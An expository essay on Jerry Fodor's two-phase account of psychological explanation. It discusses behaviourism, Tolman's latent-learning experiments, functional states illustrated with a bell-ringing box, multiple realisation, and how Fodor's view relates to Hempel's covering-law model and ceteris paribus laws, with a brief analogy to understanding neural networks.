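# Fodor's two-phase account of psychological explanation, and explaining neural networks before their internals are understood

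## What counts as explaining behaviour?

In *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that explaining behaviour requires two accounts. One predicts what an organism will do from its stimuli and internal states, describing those states only by their role in producing behaviour. The other identifies which mechanism in the organism has those states. Fodor called these accounts phases, meaning parts of a finished explanation rather than successive stages of research. He was writing about people and animals, but the question of what counts as explaining behaviour now also arises for artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour anyone can observe at length but whose inner workings researchers only partly understand.

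Many good answers to the question of why someone did something are not psychological explanations. Fodor's example is a person who bought chocolate rather than vanilla, perhaps because vanilla cost more, chocolate keeps better, or a friend asked for chocolate. Any of these reasons may be just what the questioner wanted to know. For several decades before Fodor wrote, the usual view in American laboratories of what does count as a psychological explanation came from behaviourism.

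### Stimuli, responses and what lies between them

Behaviourism began in response to a problem with evidence. Early academic psychologists relied on introspection, asking people to report on their own sensations and thoughts. Edward Tolman (1886–1959), who became one of the best-known researchers on learning in rats, described the problem in an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964). His professor at Harvard would tell students that introspection was the method of psychology, but work in the laboratory mostly involved measuring sensory and motor skills. The students did take down introspections, but as far as Tolman remembered, none of them could make much use of the reports afterwards. He was relieved when John B. Watson proposed measuring behaviour instead.

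This led behaviourists to look for laws connecting stimuli with responses. On the stimulus-response view, when a rat learns a maze, the sights, smells and pressures at each junction prompt a turn, and practice strengthens the connection between that junction and the correct turn. The favourite comparison, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Behaviourists disagreed about what strengthens the connection. Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" held that satisfying rewards were necessary, and Clark Hull later argued that a reward works by reducing a need. Watson rejected the law of effect and attributed the strengthening to how often and how recently the animal had made the response.

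By the 1930s some behaviourists were putting something between the stimulus and the response. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student of Tolman's, who remembered him saying in a lecture that the stimulus-response formula needed at least an "O", for "organism", in the middle. Tolman's more formal name for what goes there was "intervening variables". What a rat does at a choice point depends on many conditions together, such as its feeding schedule and what lies in the goal box. Tolman proposed to break this complicated dependence into manageable parts and name each one. "Drive", for instance, can stand for whatever the feeding schedule contributes.

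Hull's "habit strength" is the most exact example. In the form that MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) discuss, habit strength H is

H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t is the delay before the reward, t′ is the mismatch in time between stimulus and response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants that the experimenter fits to data. The terms before the last bracket set a ceiling on habit strength, and the last bracket moves habit strength towards it. Each reward closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction were a tenth, ten rewards would bring habit strength about 65 per cent of the way to the ceiling. Hull assumed that the measured strength of the response varies linearly with H when drive and other conditions are constant.

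MacCorquodale and Meehl held that asking whether an intervening variable such as habit strength exists amounts to asking whether the equation fits the data. Grouping the equation's brackets differently gives fifteen alternative sets of intervening variables, all equivalent. They compared such variables with electrical resistance, which sums up how much current a given voltage produces in a wire, and contrasted them with "hypothetical constructs" such as the electron, which a theorist supposes really exists. A theory about hypothetical constructs can be false even if every behavioural law that follows from it is true. Fodor's internal states seem closer to the electron, since he treats behaviour as evidence that an organism has them, while leaving open what physical form they take.

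Not every behaviourist welcomed this move inwards. B. F. Skinner had used the name "third variables" for the conditions, other than the stimulus, that affect the strength of a reflex. He suggested, in a line reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 10*, that his own science and the future cognitive psychology may have diverged when Tolman chose the word "intervening".

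### Learning without reward

The best-known evidence that stimulus and response alone could not explain behaviour came from Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day for seventeen days, and counted the wrong turns. The first group found food at the end of every run, the second never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day onwards (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*).

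If an animal learns only through reward, the first group should improve steadily and the second should not improve at all. The third should perform poorly until day 11 and then improve as slowly as the first group did in its first few days. The first group did improve steadily. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports from the 1930 data that the second group also improved slightly. The third group's errors fell abruptly. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well on day 12, after a single rewarded run, as the rats that had found food every day, and Ormrod adds that they went on to do better. Tolman used the term "latent learning" for learning that an animal's behaviour does not yet show.

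The most important comparison is between the third group on day 12 and the first group on day 2. Both had found food in the maze once, so N in Hull's formula is 1 for both. Yet the third group ran like rats that had been rewarded eleven times. The ten unrewarded runs must have changed those rats in a way that affected their behaviour once they had a reason to avoid wrong turns. An observer who had recorded only the stimuli and responses of the first ten days would have seen little sign of this change.

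It is less clear how much this proves against behaviourism. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments show conclusively that learning needs no reward and that behavioural theories could not account for the results. A defender of Hull could reply that the unrewarded rats did improve a little, so perhaps something about finishing a run, such as getting out of the maze, worked as a weak reward. Hull's theory also had separate variables for incentive and habit strength, so the food on day 11 could have changed how strongly the rats were moved to use habits they already had.

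An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa makes the weak-reward reply harder to defend. Spence was himself perhaps the most prominent animal psychologist in the stimulus-response tradition, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They ran to each side twice a day for a week, and after every run they went back to a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Going back to the cage had followed both turns equally, so it could hardly explain why the two groups preferred different sides.

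Tolman himself proposed that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. Explaining the latent-learning results requires some retained state, but not necessarily a map. Tolman also appealed to a 1946 experiment in which rats seemed to choose a shortcut towards the food when their usual path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reviews 46 later experiments and finds that only a few reproduced the main effect, but it does not conclude that this refutes cognitive maps in general.

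Fodor used learning without reward in rats to argue that a philosopher cannot settle what counts as a psychological explanation by analysing the word "explain", because experiments can overturn the answer. Suppose psychologists had agreed that explaining learned behaviour always means showing how it reduces a drive. A clear case of learning without reward would then refute a theory of learning and also show that the psychologists had been wrong about what an explanation of learning is.

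### Two limits that philosophers set

Some philosophers had tried to settle in advance what counts as explaining behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that psychologists should mainly explain our lapses. In a passage Fodor quotes, Ryle says that diagnosing our "mental impotences" takes specialised methods, whereas explaining our competences often takes only good sense, or the methods of economists, scholars and the like. Ryle has a point, since we don't normally ask a psychologist why someone added up a bill correctly.

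Fodor pointed out that Ryle had hedged his claim with the word "often". Good sense often explains lapses too, as when we say that someone was tired or forgot. If Ryle meant that psychology can explain only failures, Fodor thought he was plainly wrong. The theory of internal combustion engines explains how they run normally, and engineering schools teach that theory without a separate course on backfires. Behaviour seems different only because we seldom want the underlying explanation in daily life. An insurance agent who asks what caused a fire does not want a physical explanation, but one exists, and someone might need it on another occasion. Whether an explanation is appropriate depends on the question, not on the kind of event being explained.

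Fodor also gave examples from psychology. Theories of perceptual constancy explain how people see an object's true colour in bad light. Donald Broadbent postulated a system of filters and stores to explain how a listener can follow two conversations at once. Freud explained dreams as a way of dealing with stimuli that would otherwise interrupt sleep, and Skinner traced learned perceptual distinctions to past reinforcement. These theories need not be correct for Fodor's argument to work, as long as they attempt to explain normal performance and logic doesn't rule them out. He said that if a view of explanation would abolish most of psychology, that counts against the view. Someone who already doubted most of psychology could resist that last step, but it is hard to see why a theory of colour constancy would be the wrong kind of thing to look for.

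In "Behaviour", D. W. Hamlyn argued that a mechanism can account for movements and reactions but never for behaviour as such. The same behaviour can consist of different movements on different occasions. A greeting, for example, may be a wave or a nod, and calling either movement a greeting means interpreting it by some standard. A mechanism that produces the wave therefore explains the greeting only incidentally. Many psychologists reached a similar position for a different reason. They wanted to state their predictions in terms that required no interpretation, so that anybody could check them, and bodily movements seemed to meet that requirement.

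Fodor replied that on this rule psychologists would lose even the notion of a response. A rat has learned to press a bar if it regularly presses the bar when deprived of food. It may use either paw and press with three grams of force or six. The experimenter counts all these motions as one response because they are functionally equivalent, meaning that each stands in the right relation to the bar, to the general situation and to the animal's history. No description of the motions alone would group them this way. Tolman had come to much the same view early in his career, when he complained of Watson's "muscle-twitchism". In the sketch that Ritchie reprints, he wrote that the responses that matter to psychology are defined by the rearrangements they achieve between the organism and its surroundings.

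Hamlyn might answer that this proves his point, since the experimenter does the grouping. Fodor's next example meets that answer better than bar pressing does. Swimming to the right and running to the right in a T-shaped maze are quite different motions, yet an organism that has learned one will, in suitable circumstances, do the other without further training. The transfer is a finding about the organism, and an observer could have looked for it and failed to find it. Fodor compared the case with language, where "bachelor" and "unmarried man" sound different but mean the same, while "bank" is one sound and at least two words. In the same way, one movement can belong to different behaviours if different processes produce it. He doubted that anyone could say anything systematic about organisms' motions without sorting them by drives, goals or other states that are not directly observable.

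Fodor conceded to Hamlyn that explanations of behaviour very often cite motives, strategies and desires, and that a science limited to causal chains and causal laws would not supply such explanations. Hamlyn concluded that behaviour lies outside scientific psychology, while Fodor took the point to show that philosophers had too narrow an idea of how a science explains.

### The numbers inside a neural network

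An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds the results and passes on a number of its own. A large network has billions of parameters, including these weights. An automatic training procedure sets them by running the network on many examples and repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce the error. Activations are the numbers that the units pass on for a particular input. Developers can read every parameter and activation, which no physiologist can do for a brain, and can recompute any output from them. But they cannot tell from the numbers alone which ones matter for recognising the cat, what those numbers contribute, or which different patterns of activation do the same job. Fodor argued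 similarly that an account of the brain's circuitry alone would describe a series of chemical and electrical events but leave out their role in producing behaviour.

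## What are the two phases in Fodor's account?

A sealed box with a button on top and a bell inside is far simpler than a neural network, but it can show how Fodor's two accounts fit together. The bell rings on every second press of the button.

An observer can't predict what this box will do from the stimulus alone, since every press is alike and only half of them ring the bell. Predicting a ring whenever the previous press was silent never fails, but this rule doesn't explain how the previous press affects the bell. That press may have happened an hour ago, and it can affect the bell now only if it changed something in the box and the change lasted.

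### States known by what they do

Fodor reasoned similarly about organisms. He assumed that an organism's behaviour at any instant depends on both the stimuli reaching its senses and its internal states. How much each contributes varies with the behaviour. Knowing the stimulus helps a great deal in predicting some instinctive and conditioned behaviour, but it is often little help in predicting what a person will say.

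Some of these internal states must come from experience, because animals with the same genes but different experiences can respond very differently to something new. The laws by which experience produces them presumably differ between species too. Octopuses struggle to learn distinctions that rats learn easily, so the same history of stimulation can leave a rat and an octopus in different states. Fodor also suggested that some of the states are unstable and decay in a regular way, which might explain why old memories lose detail and become more stereotyped. These claims don't require any facts about nerve cells.

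Psychologists have to infer such states indirectly, and Fodor compared their reasoning with an astronomer's. If a radio telescope shows that a star is very active and an ordinary telescope shows that it is very dim, the astronomer might infer that the star is bright but far away. Similarly, a psychologist attributes to an organism whatever states would account for what it does. The evidence for these states is that positing them is the simplest way to explain the organism's known capacities.

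Fodor called a theory of this kind a phase-one theory and set two conditions on it. It must predict behaviour adequately from the current stimulus, and it must describe internal states functionally, by their role alone. A phase-one theory of the box needs two functional states, A and B:

| | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | No ring, then go to B | Ring, then go to A |
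| Nobody presses the button | No ring, stay in A | No ring, stay in B |

If the box starts in A, five presses will give silence, ring, silence, ring, silence and leave it in B. The table also covers sequences that nobody has tried, as Fodor required when he wrote that phase one should provide rules for predicting behaviour in indefinitely many new situations. Someone who finds the box partway through a sequence can learn its state by pressing once. The box is now in A if the bell rings and in B if it doesn't.

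The table defines state A only indirectly. A is the state in which a press is silent and leads to B, while B is the state in which a press rings the bell and leads back to A. Each definition mentions the other state, but their links to presses and rings, which anyone can observe, determine what both states are. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, as implicitly defined in this way by a table that mentions inputs and outputs.

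Christopher D. Green recounts a point that Fodor made in 1981, that functional explanations would be worthless if they only had to match inputs with outputs. One could then explain how people answer questions on all sorts of topics by postulating a "question-answering function" that maps every question to its answer. The table for the box is uncomfortably close to this, because the box does so little that describing its states is hardly different from describing its behaviour. But the table does commit the theorist to the claim that past presses affect the bell only by leaving the box in one of two conditions. A box that has had two presses should therefore behave from then on exactly like one that has had three hundred.

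Theories in psychology usually go well beyond the behaviour they start from. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, gives the example of Bruce and Young's 1986 model of face processing, a diagram of boxes and arrows. The boxes stand for jobs such as analysing an expression, recognising a familiar face, retrieving the person's identity and producing the name, and the arrows show where the output of each job goes next. Theorists who draw such diagrams typically commit to little or nothing about what in the brain does each job, but they still make predictions that could prove false. If people must retrieve an identity before they can produce a name, they should sometimes know who somebody is without being able to name them, but they should not be able to name a face without knowing whose it is.

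### Building the box twice

The table doesn't specify what is inside the box. One possibility is a relay, a switch that closes when current flows through a coil beside it. An engineer can wire the relay so that, once closed, it feeds current to its own coil and stays closed. When the relay is open, pressing the button has no effect on the bell, and releasing the button closes the relay. When the relay is closed, pressing the button sends current to the bell, and releasing the button cuts the current to the coil, so the relay opens. In this box, the open relay is state A and the closed relay is state B.

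Another builder might use an arm that rotates around a ring of twelve electrical contacts, with every other contact connected to the bell. Pressing the button sends current through the arm to the contact it is resting on, and releasing the button moves the arm to the next contact. This box has twelve arm positions but still only two functional states. The six positions where a press is silent count as state A, and the other six count as state B.

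Both devices are realisations of the table (Fodor's own word was "models"). To count as a realisation, a mechanism must produce the right behaviour and, when it receives the relevant stimuli, go through internal states that correspond in function to the ones in the theory. Fryer (1978), in *Wheels within wheels*, a doctoral thesis about mechanical models of the mind, asks readers to think of a device that turns wet hair into dry hair. A towel, an electric dryer and a Saharan breeze would all do. They have the same input and output, but it would be hard to find a series of functional states that all three go through.

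Even with the stricter requirement, there are indefinitely many possible realisations. For example, each press could pour water into a bucket that is full after two presses, tips over and strikes the bell. Fodor thought that only our ingenuity limits the list. Philosophers later used this possibility of multiple realisation to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. It is also why Fodor considered a phase-one theory inadequate by itself, however well it predicts. Someone who has only that theory knows that the organism is one of its many possible realisations, but needs the phase-two account to know which one.

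### Deutsch's learning machine

Many psychologists would have said that this was somebody else's job. Fodor's example was J. A. Deutsch, whose book *The Structural Basis of Behaviour* (1960) was one of the main influences on Fodor's paper. According to Fryer, Deutsch had complained that psychologists lacked explanations and could not even agree on what explaining is. In a passage that Fodor quotes, Deutsch allowed psychologists to infer from an animal's behaviour that learning changes something in its nervous system, but he thought it unnecessary and purely speculative for them to guess what changes.

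Deutsch based his argument on a machine that learned by changing the resting place of a rotating switch arm. He said that knowing about the arm does not help anyone understand how the machine behaves, and that no experiment on its behaviour could check whether the arm is there. A self-holding relay, or any other device that can go from one steady state to another, would have worked equally well. He took the same view of Donald Hebb's speculations about the endings of nerve fibres, and of the idea that learning alters the resistance of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He asked what behaviour one of these assumptions would explain that the others would not.

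In the bell example, the physical form of the memory makes no difference to behaviour as long as the experimenter only presses the button. But suppose she presses it once, cuts the power for a minute, restores it and presses again. The box with the relay will be silent, because the relay falls open when it loses its holding current, while the other box will ring, because its rotating arm stays where it was. Such cases matter to psychology even if, as Deutsch could reply, he never meant to explain how machines behave after power cuts. Psychologists study what a blow to the head does to recent memories, and there the physical form of the memory may well affect behaviour. Deutsch's claim seems right for any fixed table of stimuli and responses, but less safe once the experimenter may interfere in ways the table doesn't cover.

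Fodor did not make that argument. His point was that facts about the mechanism can show a phase-one theory to be false. He had little interest in whether psychologists or neurologists should study the mechanism, and joked that border disputes between fields are philosophical in the sense of the word that means "uninteresting".

### How the inside of the box can refute a theory

Suppose someone has pressed the button forty times and proposes a rival theory that the box rings on every second press up to the hundredth and never again. The theory fits all forty observations, but it needs 101 functional states, one for each number of presses from zero to ninety-nine and one for the silence afterwards. She then opens the box and finds a single relay, and nothing else that stays changed between presses. A relay has only two positions, so the box can't have 101 states. She therefore knows the rival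 theory is false without pressing the button more than a hundred times.

Fodor held that the same goes for nervous systems. Researchers can refute a functional account of an organism's behaviour by showing that its nervous system cannot take on states with the functions the account requires. Refutations as clear as the one in the relay example are likely to be rare, since it is much harder to establish what a brain cannot do. The principle also assumes that the nervous system realises some phase-one theory. Fodor called this a "blatantly empirical assumption" and accepted that it might turn out to be wrong.

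If neurological facts can rule out a phase-one theory, then a psychologist has good reason to consider the best available estimates of those facts when constructing one. The neurological guesswork Deutsch distrusted is therefore useful, and psychologists had long been doing it. Fodor noted that speculation about the physical trace a memory leaves had inspired many experiments on remembering, and that research on perception had a similar history. Psychologists restated these guesses about nerves in functional terms and tested them against behaviour. Atkinson, writing as a practising cognitive psychologist, likewise found that functional analysis and the study of the brain's material parts are distinct but closely intertwined in practice.

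So psychologists need not finish phase one before anyone starts on the neurology. In historical fact, Fodor wrote, the two kinds of research go on at the same time. (He didn't help matters by calling psychological explanation a "two-phase process".)

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The phase-two account also depends on phase one. An engineer could have a complete record of the electrical events in the box with the rotating arm, including how much current flows at every moment, how warm the wires get and which of the twelve contacts the arm is touching. The record still would not show that the arm's position matters and the warmth of the wires does not, or that six of the contacts count as one state. Fodor saw the same gap in an account of the brain's circuitry alone.

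A good engineer could work out from her record when the bell will ring, and then notice that six of the arm positions are interchangeable. She would then have written the two-state table, which is the phase-one theory. Fodor's claim is about what a complete explanation has to contain, regardless of who supplies each part or what evidence they start from. He also didn't object to functional language within neurology, such as saying that the firing of one nerve cell inhibits another. But when explaining an organism's behaviour, he regarded such statements as part of the description of the mechanism.

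Fryer passes on a suggestion from John C. Marshall that shows how little a working mechanism can explain by itself. The task is to make a device that takes in the limited and imperfect speech an infant hears and produces a grammar of the language. A man and a woman could do this by having a child. The child would meet the specification perfectly, but nobody would understand it any better than the infants they wanted to explain.

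### Camshafts and valve lifters

Fodor thought that explanations outside psychology often have the same two sides, and his main example was a car engine. A camshaft is a rotating rod with egg-shaped lobes along it. As it turns, each lobe pushes a part called a tappet, which lifts a valve and lets fuel into the cylinder. Saying that the camshaft lifts the valves at the proper time describes what it does, and adding that it displaces the tappets describes how. Fodor thought neither description was adequate without the other.

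Finding out what the camshaft does for the engine is functional analysis, in which one asks what a part of a mechanism contributes to the activities of the whole. Fodor contrasted this with microanalysis, in which one asks what something consists of. For example, water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and lightning of a stream of electrons. Progress in microanalysis often depends on better instruments or finer dissection, whereas functional analysis requires understanding what the whole mechanism characteristically does. A metallurgist could know the composition of every steel part in an engine without knowing that the lobes lift valves.

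People get confused when they look for the parts of a function. Fodor held that valve lifting, unlike a camshaft, has no parts, so it makes no sense to ask what a valve lifter consists of if "valve lifter" means the function. It does make sense to ask how a particular engine lifts its valves. One engine uses a camshaft, and another might use an electromagnet. The mistake is easy to make because we name many devices after their functions. We can ask what a can opener is made of if we mean the metal tool in the drawer, but not if we mean whatever opens cans. When people talk of building a better mousetrap, they want a new mechanism for the old function. Fodor pointed out that we also name regions of the brain after their functions, as with the "speech centre".

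Fodor used the engine to answer a familiar complaint about psychology, that one can follow a signal from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles without coming across a motive or a drive. He agreed, but added that one could also give a complete mechanical account of an engine without coming across a valve lifter. The account would mention the camshaft, so it would be silly to conclude that nothing in the engine lifts the valves.

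He went further and claimed that "A drive is not a neurological state" is a necessary truth, with the same standing as "A valve lifter is not a camshaft". This is harder to accept as it stands, since he also wrote that a camshaft, from a functional point of view, is a valve lifter. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about kinds of thing and the second is about particular things. Being a valve lifter is different from being a camshaft, because something else could lift the valves. But in this engine the thing that lifts them is a camshaft, just as the closed relay is what puts the relay box in state B. If that reading is right, Fodor's necessary truth rules out less than it appears to, because a particular pattern of nerve activity could still be what functions as hunger in a particular rat.

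### The sense in which phase one is "not causal"

Fodor also wrote that phase-one explanations are not causal, even though they cite states that produce behaviour. He was deliberately using "causal" in a narrow sense, taken from Hamlyn, in which "causal explanation" and "mechanistic explanation" are roughly interchangeable. A phase-one theory contains no information about mechanisms, so almost by definition it is not causal in this sense. Fodor added in a footnote that explanations that are not causal in the narrow sense may still be causal in a broader one.

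Fodor's example was a man who leaves abruptly when he remembers a prior engagement. The explanation cites an internal event, and someone who knew about the engagement could have predicted that a reminder would make him go. But according to Fodor, it invokes no causal laws and describes no causal chain. This makes it very different from explaining a knee jerk by tracing the nerve signal to the spinal cord and back, or explaining the path of a billiard ball.

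In the everyday sense of "cause", remembering the engagement surely caused the man to leave, since he would have stayed if he had not remembered it. Likewise, the box rang because it was in state B, and it would not have rung if the same press had come in state A. Some of what Fodor wrote in 1965 suggests the same view. He said that laws presumably determine when internal states arise and how they contribute to behaviour, and it is not obvious what these laws could be if not causal in a broad sense.

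Fodor later used the word "causal" more freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* attributes to him the view that a mature psychology will postulate states that figure in genuine causal explanations and laws. As Atkinson summarises the later position, the basic laws of physics simply hold, and there is nothing more to say about how. A law of psychology, however, holds only because some mechanism implements it, so psychologists have to back up their explanations with a theory of how the mechanism does that. Fodor therefore still required a phase-two account after he had dropped the claim that phase one is not causal.

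### What the 1968 book added

Fodor said at the start of the 1965 paper that he would not try to settle the mind-body problem, but he took it on three years later in *Psychological Explanation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he separated mentalism, the view that there are internal mental states which affect behaviour, from dualism, which adds that these are states of a non-physical substance. Philosophers who wanted to avoid dualism had usually tried to show that truths about behaviour sometimes logically imply truths about the mind, as if this were the only way to avoid it. Fodor replied that one can reject the non-physical substance and keep the internal states. The bell box illustrates this. Its state B is physical, but it is not a pattern of ringing, since the box can be in state B without making a sound.

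The book was also one of the first thorough defences of functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other internal states. This is a stronger claim than Fodor needed in the 1965 paper, because it is about what mental states are, and there he mostly described how psychologists characterise internal states when they explain behaviour. Someone could accept the two-state table as part of the best explanation of the bell and still insist that state B, in this box, is just a closed relay. In Fodor's version of functionalism, empirical psychology has to discover the causal roles, so neither common sense nor the meanings of words can settle in advance what a memory or a drive does.

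The book also discusses machines that simulate people. A machine is weakly equivalent to a person in some respect if the two behave alike, and strongly equivalent if the same kinds of process also produce their behaviour. A calculator that looks up products in a stored list may give the same answers as a child who multiplies digit by digit, but the two would be only weakly equivalent. Fryer makes a related distinction when he calls a mousetrap a weak model of a cat. A strong model would have to share the cat's structure as well as its function.

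Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974), among others, soon debated Fodor's distinction in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. One difficulty is deciding when two processes are of the same kind. The box with the relay and the box with the rotating arm go through the same process if we describe their functional states, but different processes if we describe their moving parts. For a phase-one theory, the relevant comparison is between functional states. For a person, unlike these boxes, nobody has a finished table to start from.

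## Is a functional explanation a covering-law explanation?

When Fodor published his essay in 1965, the leading account of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's covering-law model. On this view, we explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, his approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton, which began in 1955. Fodor never mentions Hempel in the essay. But the bell box's table looks like a small set of laws, and anyone who knows the box's state can use it to predict the next ring. Phase one might therefore be a special case of Hempel's model.

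### Laws and conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. When the mercury warms up too, it expands much more than the glass did, and the column climbs. The explanation combines facts about this case, such as the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about how materials expand and conduct heat. Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise. In general form:

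C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

Therefore E (a sentence describing the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. E must follow deductively from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and the premises must be true. They considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but chose truth because otherwise an explanation could be correct and then stop being correct when new evidence came in. It is more natural to say that the explanation was never correct. The model also covers explanations of laws. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws and a few facts about the earth.

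The same argument explains E if we find the laws and conditions after learning that E happened, and predicts E if we derive it from them beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed does not meet this standard, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

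They thought psychology fitted the model because psychologists explain animal and human behavior by laws of learning, even if these are less precise than the laws of physics. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel used an example from Freud to show how such an explanation can fall short. One September, Freud mistakenly wrote "October 20th" on a page of notes. He explained the slip by his impatience to see a patient who was due on that date. Even if it were a law that any slip made by someone with a strong wish expresses that wish, it would follow only that Freud's slip would express his impatience in some way, and many other slips could have done so. Hempel called Freud's explanation a partial explanation.

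Hempel compared his covering-law models with the logician's definition of a proof, which gives a standard for judging the looser proofs that mathematicians publish. He did not claim that scientists write out their explanations in this form. Fodor likewise offered his two phases as a reconstruction of psychological explanation, so both men were describing what a finished explanation has to contain.

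### Deriving a ring

Suppose the bell box is in state A at noon. Someone presses the button at 12:01 and again at 12:05, and the bell rings the second time. A covering-law explanation of the ring needs two conditions and three laws:

- C₁: At noon the box is in state A.
- C₂: From noon to 12:05, someone presses the button at 12:01 and at 12:05, and at no other time.
- L₁: Whenever someone presses the button in state A, the bell stays silent and the box goes to state B.
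- L₂: Whenever nobody presses the button, the bell stays silent and the box stays in the same state.
- L₃: Whenever someone presses the button in state B, the bell rings and the box goes to state A.

L₂ implies that the box is still in A at 12:01, so by L₁ that press is silent and puts the box in B. L₂ also implies that the box is still in B at 12:05, so by L₃ the bell rings. The conclusion follows deductively, and the derivation needs the laws. Anyone can test these laws, and they are true of a box in working order. At 12:04, an observer could have predicted the ring. A phase-one explanation can therefore take the form that Hempel and Oppenheim described.

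Two features of these laws might seem to disqualify them. One is that they are about a particular box. Salmon illustrates the problem in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. It may be true that all the apples in his refrigerator are yellow, but this doesn't explain the colour of any of them, and nobody expects a red apple to turn yellow when he puts it in. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore barred fundamental laws from mentioning particular things. They knew that this excluded Galileo's law, which mentions the earth, and counted such laws as derived from more basic ones. The laws of the bell box could at best be derived in the same way, from the laws of electricity and the facts about its wiring, and the derivation would need the phase-two account.

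The other worry is that L₃ may be true by definition. If state B is just the state in which a press rings the bell, then saying that the bell rang because the box was in B seems empty. But it isn't true by definition that the box has any such states. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, describes a technique of Frank Ramsey's that makes this clear. It replaces the names of the postulated things with variables and claims that something fits the description. For the box, the claim is roughly that there are two states, X and Y, such that the box is always in exactly one of them, a press in X is silent and leads to Y, a press in Y rings the bell and leads to X, and the box stays in the same state while nobody presses. This claim would be false of a box that rang on every third press. The claim is also a fair statement of what Fodor meant by describing states only functionally.

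The explanation of the ring is deductively complete by Hempel's standards, but inadequate by Fodor's because it doesn't identify the mechanism that has states A and B. Fodor also required an explanation to refer to internal states, which Hempel's model doesn't require. For example, a single law that boxes of this make ring on every second press, together with the fact that this was the second press, would also entail the ring.

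### Laws, but no causal laws

Fodor writes that laws presumably govern an organism's internal states, but he also says that we invoke no causal laws when we explain why the man with the engagement left. These remarks are consistent if "causal" means roughly "mechanistic", as it does in his essay, because laws about internal states don't describe mechanisms.

Hempel and Oppenheim used "causal law" more broadly, for any statement of a general, exceptionless connection between kinds of event. When they said that the conditions jointly cause the event, they meant only that such laws connect the conditions with the event. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are causal laws by this definition, although they don't mention a relay or any other part.

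Fodor made the difference harder to see by saying that the explanation of the man's departure isn't causal in the usual sense. Hempel and Oppenheim had reported that philosophers often used "causal" for the kind of explanation they described, and many of Fodor's readers would therefore have had that broader sense in mind.

Fodor's example also proves less than he wanted, because it doesn't show that a fully developed phase-one theory would contain no laws. "He left because he remembered an engagement" is an everyday remark, and everyday remarks usually leave out the laws they rely on. Hempel's example is the remark that the butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan. Hempel called such explanations elliptical and thought them harmless, since anyone can fill in the missing law if necessary. Fodor's remark about the man may be elliptical in the same way.

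Another reason to hesitate to speak of causal laws here is that any law behind the explanation has exceptions, and Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow causal laws to have any. Fodor said that the explanation might have been enough to predict the man's departure *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). A man who remembers his engagement may stay anyway because it is pouring with rain.

### Other things being equal

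This qualification became important in Fodor's later philosophy. According to *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations* (1994), he long held that all the laws of the "special sciences", which study only some kinds of thing, as psychology and geology do, hold only other things being equal. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) gives a typical example. If a person wants something and believes that a certain action is the most efficient way to get it, she will attempt that action. But she won't if she expects it to have consequences she would hate even more, thinks she can't do it, gets distracted, or has a severe brain haemorrhage, and nobody can say precisely where the list of exceptions ends.

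Such a law doesn't fit easily into Hempel's schema. To derive what the person will do, we need the premise that other things are equal, and nobody can fully state that premise if nobody can complete the list. The law also risks becoming empty. If a theorist can blame every failure on other things not being equal, the law means only that people will do what they think best unless they don't. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) say their own view, "put crudely", is that laws of this kind do not exist.

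Fodor later connected these laws with mechanisms. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes him from 1987 as saying that a special science almost always needs one vocabulary for its laws and another for the mechanisms that sustain them, which belong "one level down". Fodor's example was the rough law that tall parents have tall children. Genes are responsible for this, but the genetic explanation does not involve the property of being tall.

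The bell box shows how this could help with exceptions. A power cut can put the relay box back in state A without anybody pressing the button, which breaks L₂. This exception can't be stated in terms of presses, rings and states A and B, because it is about current in a coil, but an electrician can explain it easily. The box with the rotating arm survives the power cut, though a rusty bearing might stop it. A table that covers both boxes can't list every exception, because each realisation has its own ways of failing. "Other things being equal" stands for whatever each realisation needs to keep working.

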